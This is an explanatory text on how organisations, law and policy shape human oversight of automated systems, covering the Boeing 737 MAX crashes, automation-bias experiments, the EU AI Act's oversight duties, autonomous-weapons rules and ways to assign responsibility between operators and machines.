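A hospital decides whether its doctors use detection software, how many patients they see and how often they work without the software. Employers make such choices long before an operator faces a particular decision, and can change that decision without giving a direct order. Colleagues, professional habits and national culture may also affect how an operator uses a machine, although there is less evidence about them.

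### Six ways an employer affects a decision

An employer's policy affects a decision by changing the operator's workload, trust, skill or authority to act.

| What the organisation decides | What changes for the operator | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which equipment to buy | Workload and trust | Experiments on displays and reliability; accident reports |
| How many operators to employ | Workload | Experiments on task load; estimates such as fan-out |
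| What training to give | Skill and trust | Experiments in which trainees met failures; accident reports |
| When operators must use the automation | Skill and authority | Accident reports; the disputed Polish colonoscopy study |
| How much output to demand | Workload | Records from one software company; accident reports |
| How to treat people who override the machine | Authority | Surveys about speaking up; accident reports |

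The experiments mostly test how these changes affect decisions. Showing that a particular employer caused them usually takes company records or an accident report.

An airline's policy on automation can affect its pilots' manual flying skills, as a 2013 accident illustrates. An Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 became too slow while landing at San Francisco and hit a seawall, and three passengers died. The NTSB found that the airline's policy emphasised full use of automation and did not encourage pilots to fly by hand on normal flights. It judged that the pilot would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power if he had flown more by hand in training. This judgement is plausible but cannot be tested.

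*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) applies the term "automation bias" to organisations as well as individuals. An organisation's rules can lead it to favour a system's output over contrary evidence, even if each employee has doubts.

How an organisation treats people who override a machine can matter as much as its written rules. If missing a real failure is 20 times as harmful as a needless override, the rule for alarms sets the threshold for overriding at about a 5 per cent chance of failure. If a manager reprimands people for needless overrides, and this makes each one five times as bad for the operator, the threshold rises to 5 ÷ (5 + 20), or 20 per cent. An operator who thinks there is a 16 per cent chance of failure would now leave the machine alone, despite trusting it no more than before.

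### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed all 346 people on board. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces the crashes to decisions made over several years at Boeing and the FAA. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, using an estimated 600,000 pages of records.

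The aircraft had larger engines than its predecessor, which tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail. MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It used one of two sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

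The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four assumptions Boeing made about how pilots would respond if MCAS activated by mistake. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem and could counter it with the normal controls, and that doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately adjust the aircraft to relieve the force on the control column, and that they would follow a memorised procedure, which included using two switches to cut power to the stabiliser's motor.

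Boeing's assumptions about pilot response were consistent with FAA guidance, and the expected response time in federal guidelines was four seconds. But a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS movement in a simulator in November 2012, and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, airlines or pilots, although the rules did not require it to.

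Boeing rated the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". These ratings determine the safety requirements a system has to meet, so the requirements here depended partly on an assumption about how people would behave.

The simulator tests behind the rating were also easier than a real failure. Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor fault that might cause this movement. A faulty sensor can also set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The test pilots therefore had one clear problem, while the accident crews had to decide which of several to deal with first.

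In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and gave it more power to move the stabiliser. According to the NTSB, pilots then reassessed the hazard in a simulator and Boeing kept the same hazard rating. The House committee criticises Boeing for failing to re-evaluate MCAS. These accounts can both be right, because Boeing later acknowledged that it had not repeated its analyses of single and multiple failures after the change.

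### Manuals, training and certification

Hours after senior managers approved the 2016 redesign of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove references to MCAS from the crew manual, where pilots could have learned about the system. FAA officials agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

Boeing also had a financial reason to keep training short. Under a 2011 contract, it would owe Southwest Airlines at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 aircraft on order and options on another 191, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Avoiding simulator training became a design objective. In 2013, Boeing's management rejected an additional airspeed indicator partly because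 it might have led to a simulator requirement.

In 2016 the FAA provisionally approved computer-based training and estimated that it would take about two hours. When some foreign airlines asked about simulator training the following year, Boeing's chief technical pilot opposed it and persuaded at least one not to use it.

Some of the people checking the aircraft for the FAA were Boeing employees, known as authorised representatives. The FAA delegates this work because manufacturers' staff know the design well, but it means the representatives assess their own employer's product. In 2013, one of them agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. The minutes recorded a warning that emphasising a new function might lead to more certification work and training. In 2015, a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing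 delivered the aircraft with that weakness.

In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded reported "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. In a draft survey of FAA safety staff in 2020, 34 per cent cited fear of retribution as a reason employees did not report safety issues. The surveys concern engineers and regulators, so they are only indirect evidence about pilots who override automation.

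Boeing's chief project engineer approved the redesign of MCAS without knowing that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. He told the committee that he relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom he supervised. He therefore lacked facts that other people in the company had, as the watch officer on the Royal Majesty did.

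### The two accidents

The day before the first crash, a mechanic replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia. On the next flight, the new sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, recognised what was happening and told the crew how to respond. The captain cut power to the stabiliser's motor, restored it, saw the problem return and cut it again. The crew then flew safely to Jakarta.

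The captain recorded several alerts in the maintenance log, but not the unexpected stabiliser movements or the use of the cutout switches. The next crew took off on 29 October 2018 with the same fault. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the pilots countered most of the movements before losing control. The aircraft crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard.

In November, the FAA told pilots to respond to such failures by cutting power to the stabiliser's motor and leaving it off. In December, it estimated that without a software fix there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, saying it lacked the data to justify grounding them.

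An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard. Its left angle-of-attack sensor had read 59 degrees higher than the right one. Flight data suggest that the crew cut power to the stabiliser motor while the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column. About 32 seconds before impact, they apparently had the power back on and briefly used the motor to try to raise the nose. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed it down again.

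Some commentators blamed the airlines and their pilots. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and investigators rejected photographs that a mechanic had offered as proof of the sensor repair. But both Lion Air pilots had more than 4,000 hours on 737s. An earlier crew survived the same fault, which is some evidence that knowing the right procedure could save the aircraft. That crew, however, also had a third person with no flying duties to distract him, an advantage the next crew should not have needed.

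### Decisions made outside the cockpit

| Decision | Who made it | Effect on the pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Let MCAS depend on one sensor | Boeing | One fault could turn the software against them |
| Leave out a central display that ranks alerts | Boeing, with an FAA exception | They had to set priorities themselves |
| Avoid simulator training | Boeing, with FAA approval | They had less chance to practise |
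| Remove MCAS from the manual | Boeing, with FAA approval | They did not know the system existed |
| Postpone repair of the "AOA disagree" alert | Boeing | Most aircraft could not warn them that the sensors disagreed |
| Leave the cutout switches out of the log | The previous Lion Air captain | The next crew did not learn what had worked |
| Keep the aircraft flying after the first crash | The FAA | The Ethiopian crew had the same software |

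Boeing discovered in August 2017 that the "AOA disagree" alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, so it did not work on more than 80 per cent of the fleet. Boeing planned to correct this in 2020 and did not tell airlines until after the first crash. Lion Air's manual, dated August 2018, still described the alert as if it worked.

The officers on the Royal Majesty relied too much on a device they used every day. Before the Lion Air crash, most 737 MAX pilots did not know about MCAS, so they could neither trust nor distrust it. Organisational decisions affected the crew mainly by increasing their workload in an emergency and denying them knowledge they could have used. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, this was abuse of automation by its designers and managers rather than misuse by the pilots.

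### Changes after the crashes

The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, following China, the European Union and Canada. Shepardson (2019) reports that, according to FAA deputy administrator Dan Elwell, the planned software would stop MCAS from operating if the two sensors differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and would let it operate only once unless the problem had been completely resolved. The sensors had differed by about 20 degrees in one accident and 59 in the other, so the new sensor comparison alone should have prevented MCAS from activating in both.

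The FAA allowed Boeing 737 MAX flights to resume in November 2020 and required pilots to train in a simulator. The NTSB had already made seven recommendations, which went beyond MCAS. It said that manufacturers should consider every alert that might accompany a failure when they make assumptions about how pilots will respond, and that the FAA should develop validated ways to test those assumptions. It also wanted systems that show pilots which action to take first.

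The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA, 2023) later reviewed the recommendations from several bodies. The review's twelve topics include pilot response times and the choice of representative pilots for tests. The choice matters because test pilots regularly fly unusual manoeuvres and usually know that something is about to fail. If a test pilot takes more than ten seconds to respond, a manufacturer should expect some airline pilots to take longer.

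### Are two people better than one?

Airlines put two pilots in a cockpit partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (*Automation bias and errors*, 2000) tested whether this works for mistakes involving automation. Two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation had not flagged, and to follow automated advice that other information contradicted.

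The equal error rates suggest that the partners mostly missed the same events, perhaps because they were watching the same display or each assumed the other was checking. An employer who adds a second operator should therefore give that person a separate source of information or a specific duty to check.

Skitka and colleagues also varied the instructions and found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. People can check wrong advice, but when the system misses an event, they have to notice it without a prompt. Such training would therefore probably have done little for the officers of the Royal Majesty, whose receiver changed mode in a way that was easy to miss.

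Airlines try to improve teamwork through crew resource management, which teaches pilots to seek their colleagues' opinions and use each person's abilities. They developed it after accidents that investigators blamed on the crew, and later extended it to cabin crew and ground staff, according to Shively, Lachter and colleagues of NASA and San Jose State University. Hospitals have adopted it too.

In *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities Regarding System Failures*, ten crews flew a full flight simulator without knowing that a system would fail. Crews performed better if they showed more knowledge of the automation, used procedures better, had a more suitable attitude to automation and worked better as a team. But with ten crews, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the study could reliably detect only very strong relationships. More capable pilots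 may be better at both teamwork and flying, in which case teaching teamwork would help less than the correlation suggests.

### Holding people accountable

Making somebody answerable for the result is a simple response to automation bias, but experiments conflict on whether it works. In a 2000 study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found fewer automation-bias errors among people who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In an Arizona State University thesis, Wilkins cites their work as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but notes surprisingly little research on accountability and automation.

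Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in simulated flights and found no significant effect of making them accountable. Professional pilots already answer for their flights, so an experimenter's request may have added little. When the researchers compared the pilots afterwards, those who said they felt more accountable were more likely to check the automation against other information and less likely to make errors. Conscientious pilots probably feel more accountable and check more anyway, so this doesn't show that a sense of accountability caused the checking.

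The pilots also tended to "remember" cues that they had expected but that never appeared. Airlines that rely on pilots' reports to learn about automation failures should therefore check those reports against recorded flight data.

Accountability can also change what people try to achieve. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, participants worked alongside an AI partner, and some expected to have to justify their strategy. These participants shared more resources with the AI and took longer over decisions, but did not report a higher workload. They did worse on their own part of the task, while their AI partners did better. Whether this is an improvement depends on how an employer values the two parts of the work, and a manager who looked only at individual scores would see a decline.

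### Reputation and professional opinion

Operators often hear about a machine before they use it, and what they hear can affect how they respond to it, as gossip did in the alarm experiment that Lee and See cite. A product's name can have a similar effect. Boeing presented the MAX as a 737 that experienced pilots could fly after a short computer course, which gave them good reason to expect it to behave like the 737 they already knew.

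An individual machine can have a reputation too, and a maintenance log is one way to pass it on. The Lion Air captain recorded part of the aircraft's recent history in the log but left out the part his colleagues most needed. The two crews might have filled the gap by talking, but an airline cannot depend on crews happening to meet.

Members of a profession may also share views about what automation should be allowed to do. Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026) describes a study by Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik, who analysed written comments from 1,009 captains and mates on Norwegian ships. They identified twelve conditions for the safe use of automation and autonomy at sea. The officers felt strongly that people should remain on board to handle unforeseen events. They wanted the technology introduced gradually, with crews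 aboard for a long period and competent outsiders assessing safety. They also wanted proof that the ships could cope in different conditions. One officer did not want to meet an autonomous ship in waves above 4 metres if it failed to take the bad-weather route.

These comments are good evidence of what the officers think, but they do not show which conditions would make ships safer. Seafarers know the work better than most designers, and their request to test ships in bad weather is easy to justify. But they could lose their jobs to crewless ships, which may affect their views. Officers with strong opinions are also probably more likely to write comments. A shipping company should still take the answers seriously, because officers who doubt a system may switch it off or refuse to work with it.

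Public acceptance affects operators less directly. It determines whether there is an operator, and how much authority that person has, more than how the operator responds to a particular alarm. If passengers refused to board crewless ferries, for example, companies would have to keep officers on the bridge.

### Differences between countries

Chien, Lewis and colleagues point out that most studies of trust in automation have used Western participants, mainly from the United States. Average trust levels in those studies may therefore be a poor guide to operators elsewhere. To compare countries, they developed a trust questionnaire and tested it in the United States, Germany, Taiwan and Turkey. In *Cross-Country Validation of a Cultural Scale in Measuring Trust in Automation* (2015), they report that it measured trust reliably across these groups. This matters because people in one country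 may simply choose more extreme answers than people in another.

The following year, Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2016), in *Influence of cultural factors in dynamic trust in automation*, found significant differences in attitudes between participants in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey, which they chose to represent three types of culture. In a "dignity" culture such as the United States, people are supposed to base their sense of worth mainly on their own judgement. In a "face" culture such as Taiwan, it is supposed to depend more on their standing in a social hierarchy, and in an "honour" culture such as Turkey, on a reputation they have to defend.

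The team also studied how people use automation, since a difference in attitude may not affect behaviour. In *Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use*, Chien and colleagues (2020) had 120 people from each country work with versions of an automated route planner that differed in how much they did and how much they showed the user. The researchers expected the three groups to differ in how readily they trusted the planner, how much they needed to see before using it, and how willing they were to use higher degrees of automation.

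Chien and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot isolate the effect of national culture. The groups of college participants they compared may also have differed in computer skills or experience with automation. Recruiting more people from the same colleges would make the averages more precise but would not remove this problem. A better test would measure each person's cultural values and compare people within the same country as well as between countries, but the team had no validated measure of those values at the time.

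A statistically significant difference can also be small. With 120 people in each group, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation is enough for significance, and the two groups' scores would still overlap by about 90 per cent. An airline that assumed from a pilot's nationality that the pilot trusted automation too much would often be wrong.

### Is the evidence mostly from accidents?

Many organisational explanations come from studying accidents, so the objection to AcciMaps applies to them too. Investigators would probably also have found deadlines, cost cuts and worried engineers at a manufacturer whose aircraft had never crashed.

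The Boeing records are stronger evidence than interviews alone after an accident. Boeing's staff wrote about the slow test pilot, the training costs and the single sensor years before the crashes, so hindsight cannot have altered what they wrote. The documents are good evidence of what people knew and why they made certain choices, but weaker evidence of what would have happened had they chosen differently. Comparing the two sensors would almost certainly have stopped MCAS from activating, but it is much less certain that simulator training would have saved either crew.

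Experiments provide some support that does not depend on accidents, showing that training can reduce errors of commission and that a second person does not automatically reduce errors. But the participants rarely worked under a manager who could promote or dismiss them, so experiments are a weak test of the effects of production pressure or fear of blame.

Field studies can include those pressures. The software company's records showed that human review became less thorough after management set an output target, but there was no similar company without a target for comparison. Kahn and colleagues compare how the US Army operated its Patriot air-defence system with how the US Navy operated Aegis, but the two services differed in equipment and missions as well as in organisation. An airline could get better evidence by introducing a new policy on manual flying at some of its bases a year before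 the others, then using simulator checks to compare how well pilots at each base took over when automation failed.

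## What the law asks of the operator

Many laws and military rules now require a person to oversee an automated system. These rules affect decisions only indirectly. They place a duty on an organisation, which must then appoint an overseer. The overseer needs enough information and time to judge what the system is doing, and the power to stop it. If something still goes wrong, a court or an employer decides who is liable, which affects how people behave afterwards.

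The chain can break at any step. 737 MAX pilots had the duty, role and power to stop MCAS, but before the first crash most did not know it existed.

Suppose a recruiter must be able to overrule a program that ranks job applicants. She gets 240 applications in an eight-hour day, or one every two minutes. If she needs five minutes to read an application well enough to challenge its ranking, she can review only 96. The program's ranking stands unchecked for the other 144, or 60 per cent, even though her employer has given her the role and the power to overrule it.

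### Article 14 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets oversight duties for "high-risk" AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used in a field listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit checks, education or law enforcement. Others are high-risk because they are part of products, such as lifts and medical devices, that are regulated under the laws listed in Annex I. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it. In the example, the provider is the software company and the deployer is the recruiter's employer.

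Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
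- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

The list covers situation awareness, calibrated trust and authority to act, without using those terms. It applies only "as appropriate and proportionate" and sets no measurable target, such as the share of errors an overseer should catch. The safe halt can also be hard to provide. Stopping a ranking program does no harm, but the operator of the Watchkeeper drone destroyed it by cutting its engine in flight.

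Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. As with Skitka and colleagues' two-person crews, a second person may add little unless the checks are separate in practice. The rule does not apply to police, border, migration or asylum work where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

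### Automation bias as a legal term

Article 14 of the AI Act names automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act names no other psychological bias, and they know of no earlier EU rule that mentions a cognitive bias.

One objection is that the duty falls on the wrong party. The provider has to make awareness of automation bias possible, but the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace, where some of its causes also lie. For example, a recruiter may have only two minutes per applicant, and the software company can put a warning on the screen but cannot give the recruiter more time.

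Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. To prove that an overseer was biased, a regulator would need to know what an unbiased one would have decided. In recruitment there is often no agreed right answer. The problem is smaller in medicine, where a later test may show whether a scan showed a tumour.

Training about automation bias did not reduce errors of omission in Skitka and colleagues' experiment, so a provider could fully meet Article 14's awareness requirement without making these errors less common. While legislators were drafting the Act, the European Parliament cited experiments on automation bias and called for safety by design and suitable training to overcome it. The recitals of the final Act do not repeat this.

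### What the deployer must do

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

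"Support" could reasonably include enough time, but the article does not define the word or set a staffing level, and it leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. A piece published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. A chart shows who has the role, but a regulator would learn more from the number of cases each overseer handles in an hour and from what happened to people who overrode the system.

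The duty to suspend use belongs to the organisation, not to the individual overseer. Suppose a recruiter notices that a program that ranks applicants marks down everyone who took a career break. She can reverse individual rankings, and perhaps halt the program for an afternoon, but she has to persuade someone else in the organisation to suspend its use.

### When the duties start

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the fields in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The recruiter's employer has to comply about eight months before a hospital with a high-risk diagnostic device.

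According to the regulation, the delay was mainly because the technical standards and the national bodies that will enforce the rules were late. By October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers keep up to date. The regulation also softened a general duty on training. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding. Deployers must still choose competent and trained overseers.

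The new dates had not changed by 20 November 2026. *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (Legal 500, 2026) explains that they are fixed regardless of when the remaining standards appear. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities have a separate transitional rule. A private employer could therefore buy a ranking program in November 2027 and use it for years without these duties.

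### Human judgment over weapons

The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) issued in 2012 and revised in 2017 and 2023. It requires the armed services to design these weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

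The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) notes that the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Much of the judgment therefore has to come before launch. The directive also requires senior approval for development, realistic testing, operator training, and limits on the time and area of an attack that match the commander's intentions.

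*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, still treated the 2023 version as current policy that January. Deveraux complains that the policy uses "appropriate" nearly two dozen times without telling commanders what they must do before using a weapon. A flexible word has some advantages, because a crew defending a ship against missiles has seconds to decide, while people planning an attack on a building may have days. But an operator cannot tell in advance whether he has exercised enough judgment, and an investigator has no clear standard to apply afterwards.

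### Meaningful human control

Campaigners for stricter rules usually ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase that also lacks an agreed definition. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) gives one of the more precise versions. In it, a decision is "moral" if it affects human values such as safety, privacy or freedom, and meaningful human control requires that people make all the moral decisions. They must also have enough time, information and situation awareness, so signing off on a decision they had no chance to consider does not count.

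A machine may still carry out a moral decision that a person has already made. A guided torpedo does this when it hits the ship its crew chose. This is less clear for a naval mine that explodes when it detects the sound of a certain type of ship, and even less clear for an uncrewed vessel that attacks anything it classifies as a threat. Van Diggelen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no sharp boundary and that experts have to judge how much freedom the machine has in interpreting its orders.

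Van Diggelen and colleagues also distinguish control by when people exercise it. With prior control, people settle a question before the moral problem arises, for example when they plan a mission. With real-time control, they decide as the problem arises, for example by taking over a robot remotely. Planners have time to think but cannot know what the situation will be. A real-time operator can have current information if the radio link works, but may have only seconds to use it. The researchers recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for last-minute changes.

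In a more practical 2020 report, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross sorted control measures by what they act on. Here are the measures for an invented example, a gun that protects a military base from drones.

| What the measure acts on | Example | When people mainly exercise control |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon's use | It fires only at small aircraft, within 2 kilometres, for six hours | Beforehand |
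| The surroundings | The base closes the area to civilian aircraft | Beforehand, with checks during use |
| The interaction between person and weapon | An operator watches and can veto a shot | In real time |

One measure can partly make up for a weakness in another. An operator with two seconds to veto a shot can do very little, but less depends on the veto if no civilian aircraft are nearby. This makes the operator's workload part of the legal question, since a veto that works when an operator is watching one gun may be worthless when the operator is watching eight.

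### Deveraux's four pillars

Deveraux wants US military policy to focus less on what an operator can do after launch and more on what people must do before it. His first pillar is certification, or special training for those who plan or operate autonomous weapons. Under the second, authority, the policy would state which commanders may order the weapons' use and what they must do first. Restrictions would include limits on targets and places, with a checklist for each mission covering flight paths, attack areas and how long a weapon may operate without human contact. Under accountability, commanders would answer for unintended attacks, with compulsory investigations and a shared mishap record like the one for aviation safety.

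In his view, a trained and certified staff that plans a lawful attack has already exercised appropriate human judgment. He would also redefine "the loop" to include the weapon's design and the choice of its mission, so that no weapon could count as outside human control.

The four pillars account for operators' limits by moving difficult decisions to people who have time to make them. Redefining the loop so that every weapon counts as under human control is a worse idea, because the phrase would no longer distinguish careful use from reckless use. Even with a checklist, planners who approve an area at dawn cannot know that refugees will enter it at noon, so a person or a machine has to notice them. The training would also have little direct research behind it, since Shekh and colleagues found no study of how field operators decide to deploy these weapons.

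### The Geneva talks of 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. On 5 September 2026 they agreed on a non-binding text that could become the basis for international rules. The United States wanted flexibility in the parts about human judgment, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

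The text affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that negotiators removed, among other things, references to design and development and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, so its description of the text as "watered down" is not neutral. The deletions still matter to an operator, who can hardly exercise judgment over a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict or explain.

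The convention's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. It gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Nearly 100 states had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports. The convention works by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. Until states reach an agreement, the existing laws of war and each country's own policies apply.

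### Duties that people cannot perform

In 2022 Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting an algorithm's errors. Worse, he argued, the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems, because officials can answer any objection by saying that a person makes the final decision. Johannes Walter of the ZEW research institute similarly says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see oversight as "a panacea".

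Suppose a program wrongly rejects 10 per cent of valid benefit claims, and a reviewer catches one in five of these errors. The agency still rejects 8 per cent of valid claims. If the agency would have used the program anyway, the reviewer has helped a little. But if it would have dropped the program without the reassurance of a reviewer, and its staff used to reject only 5 per cent of valid claims, the oversight rule has made claimants worse off. Green's objection therefore depends on whether oversight rules change which systems governments adopt, which is much harder to establish than how many errors people miss.

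The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is also too strong as a general rule. In Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, a person and an AI system working together tended to outperform either alone when the person alone was better than the AI. Oversight is least likely to work where the machine is much better than its overseer, or where the overseer has no evidence besides the machine's output. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public or its representatives decide whether to approve the proposal.

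### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe operators who take the blame when an automated system fails. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the moral and legal damage, which protects the technology and its makers. Van Diggelen and colleagues, who write "crumble zone", give the example of a car that suddenly hands control to its driver in difficult traffic. The driver is formally in charge but has too little time and information to do anything useful.

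The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe is a less clear-cut example. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the test driver, whose job was to watch the road and intervene, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The NTSB found that she had been looking at her phone, so she had some control over the outcome. It also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and failing to guard against complacency. The company had given one person a long and mostly uneventful monitoring task, much like the one Mackworth studied.

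To separate fair blame from a crumple zone, an investigator can ask whether a competent, attentive person with the same information and time would have prevented the accident. A simulator can help answer this if the participants do not know what is about to fail. If most of them also fail to prevent the accident, the fault lies mainly in the design of the system or the job. The answer may be mixed, as it probably is for the Tempe crash, where an attentive driver might well have braked but few people could have stayed attentive night after night.

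### Better design, tests and shared liability

Supporters of oversight duties can reply that the law does not have to depend on the overseer's vigilance. Article 14 already requires systems to be designed for effective oversight, and Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards refer to current research on automation bias. A standard could, for example, require a recruitment program to hide its ranking until the recruiter has formed a first opinion. The standard would have to take the program's accuracy into account, because deciding first can also cause mistakes.

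A regulator could also test the oversight itself by having the employer plant applications that the program is known to rank wrongly and count how many the recruiters correct. If they correct 10 out of 50, the best estimate of their catch rate is 20 per cent, and the true rate is probably between about 11 and 33 per cent. That is precise enough to show that oversight is weak, but not to compare two similar departments. Article 14 does not require such a test. Planted cases take up working time, and recruiters who know about them may be more careful than usual, but the results would provide the evidence that Green says is missing.

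Liability does not have to fall on one person. In tort law, the law of compensation for harm, some courts divide fault between several parties, for example 60 per cent to a manufacturer, 30 per cent to an employer and 10 per cent to an operator. The EU's revised product liability directive covers software and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, the manufacturer of a defective product cannot reduce what it owes an injured person because somebody else, such as an operator, also made a mistake. This weakens one reason to blame the operator. However, the directive deals with compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help a rejected job applicant or an operator facing dismissal or prosecution.

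### How much of the outcome is the operator's?

Dividing responsibility would be easier with a way to measure it. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, use one based on entropy, a measure of how uncertain something is. A choice that is equally likely to go either way has an entropy of 1 bit, and a completely predictable choice has an entropy of 0. For a choice between two actions, their measure is

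responsibility = *H*(action, given the system's output) ÷ *H*(action)

where *H* is entropy. It runs from 0, if the system's output completely determines what the person does, to 1, if the output makes no difference.

Suppose the ranking program recommends rejecting half of all applicants, and the recruiter follows it equally often whether it recommends rejection or an interview. She then also rejects half, so *H*(action) is 1 bit. If she follows the program 90 per cent of the time, the uncertainty left once its recommendation is known is

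−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 0.47

and her responsibility is 0.47 ÷ 1, or 0.47.

| How often she follows the program | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

Douer and Meyer tested the measure in two laboratory experiments in which people classified items with the help of systems of differing ability. They calculated how much responsibility an ideal user would have in each condition, measured how much the participants took on, and asked them to judge their own contribution. The ideal values correlated strongly with both the measured values and the participants' judgements. People therefore seem to have a fairly good sense of when they contribute less, although the correlation could be strong even if everyone overrates their contribution.

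The main exception was people who were poor at the task and had a much better system to help them. They relied on it too little and so took on more responsibility than they should have. Douer and Meyer conclude that a person working with a far superior system will contribute little to the outcome, even if their formal role is a major one. If so, an employer cannot make the recruiter responsible in this sense just by putting her name on the decision.

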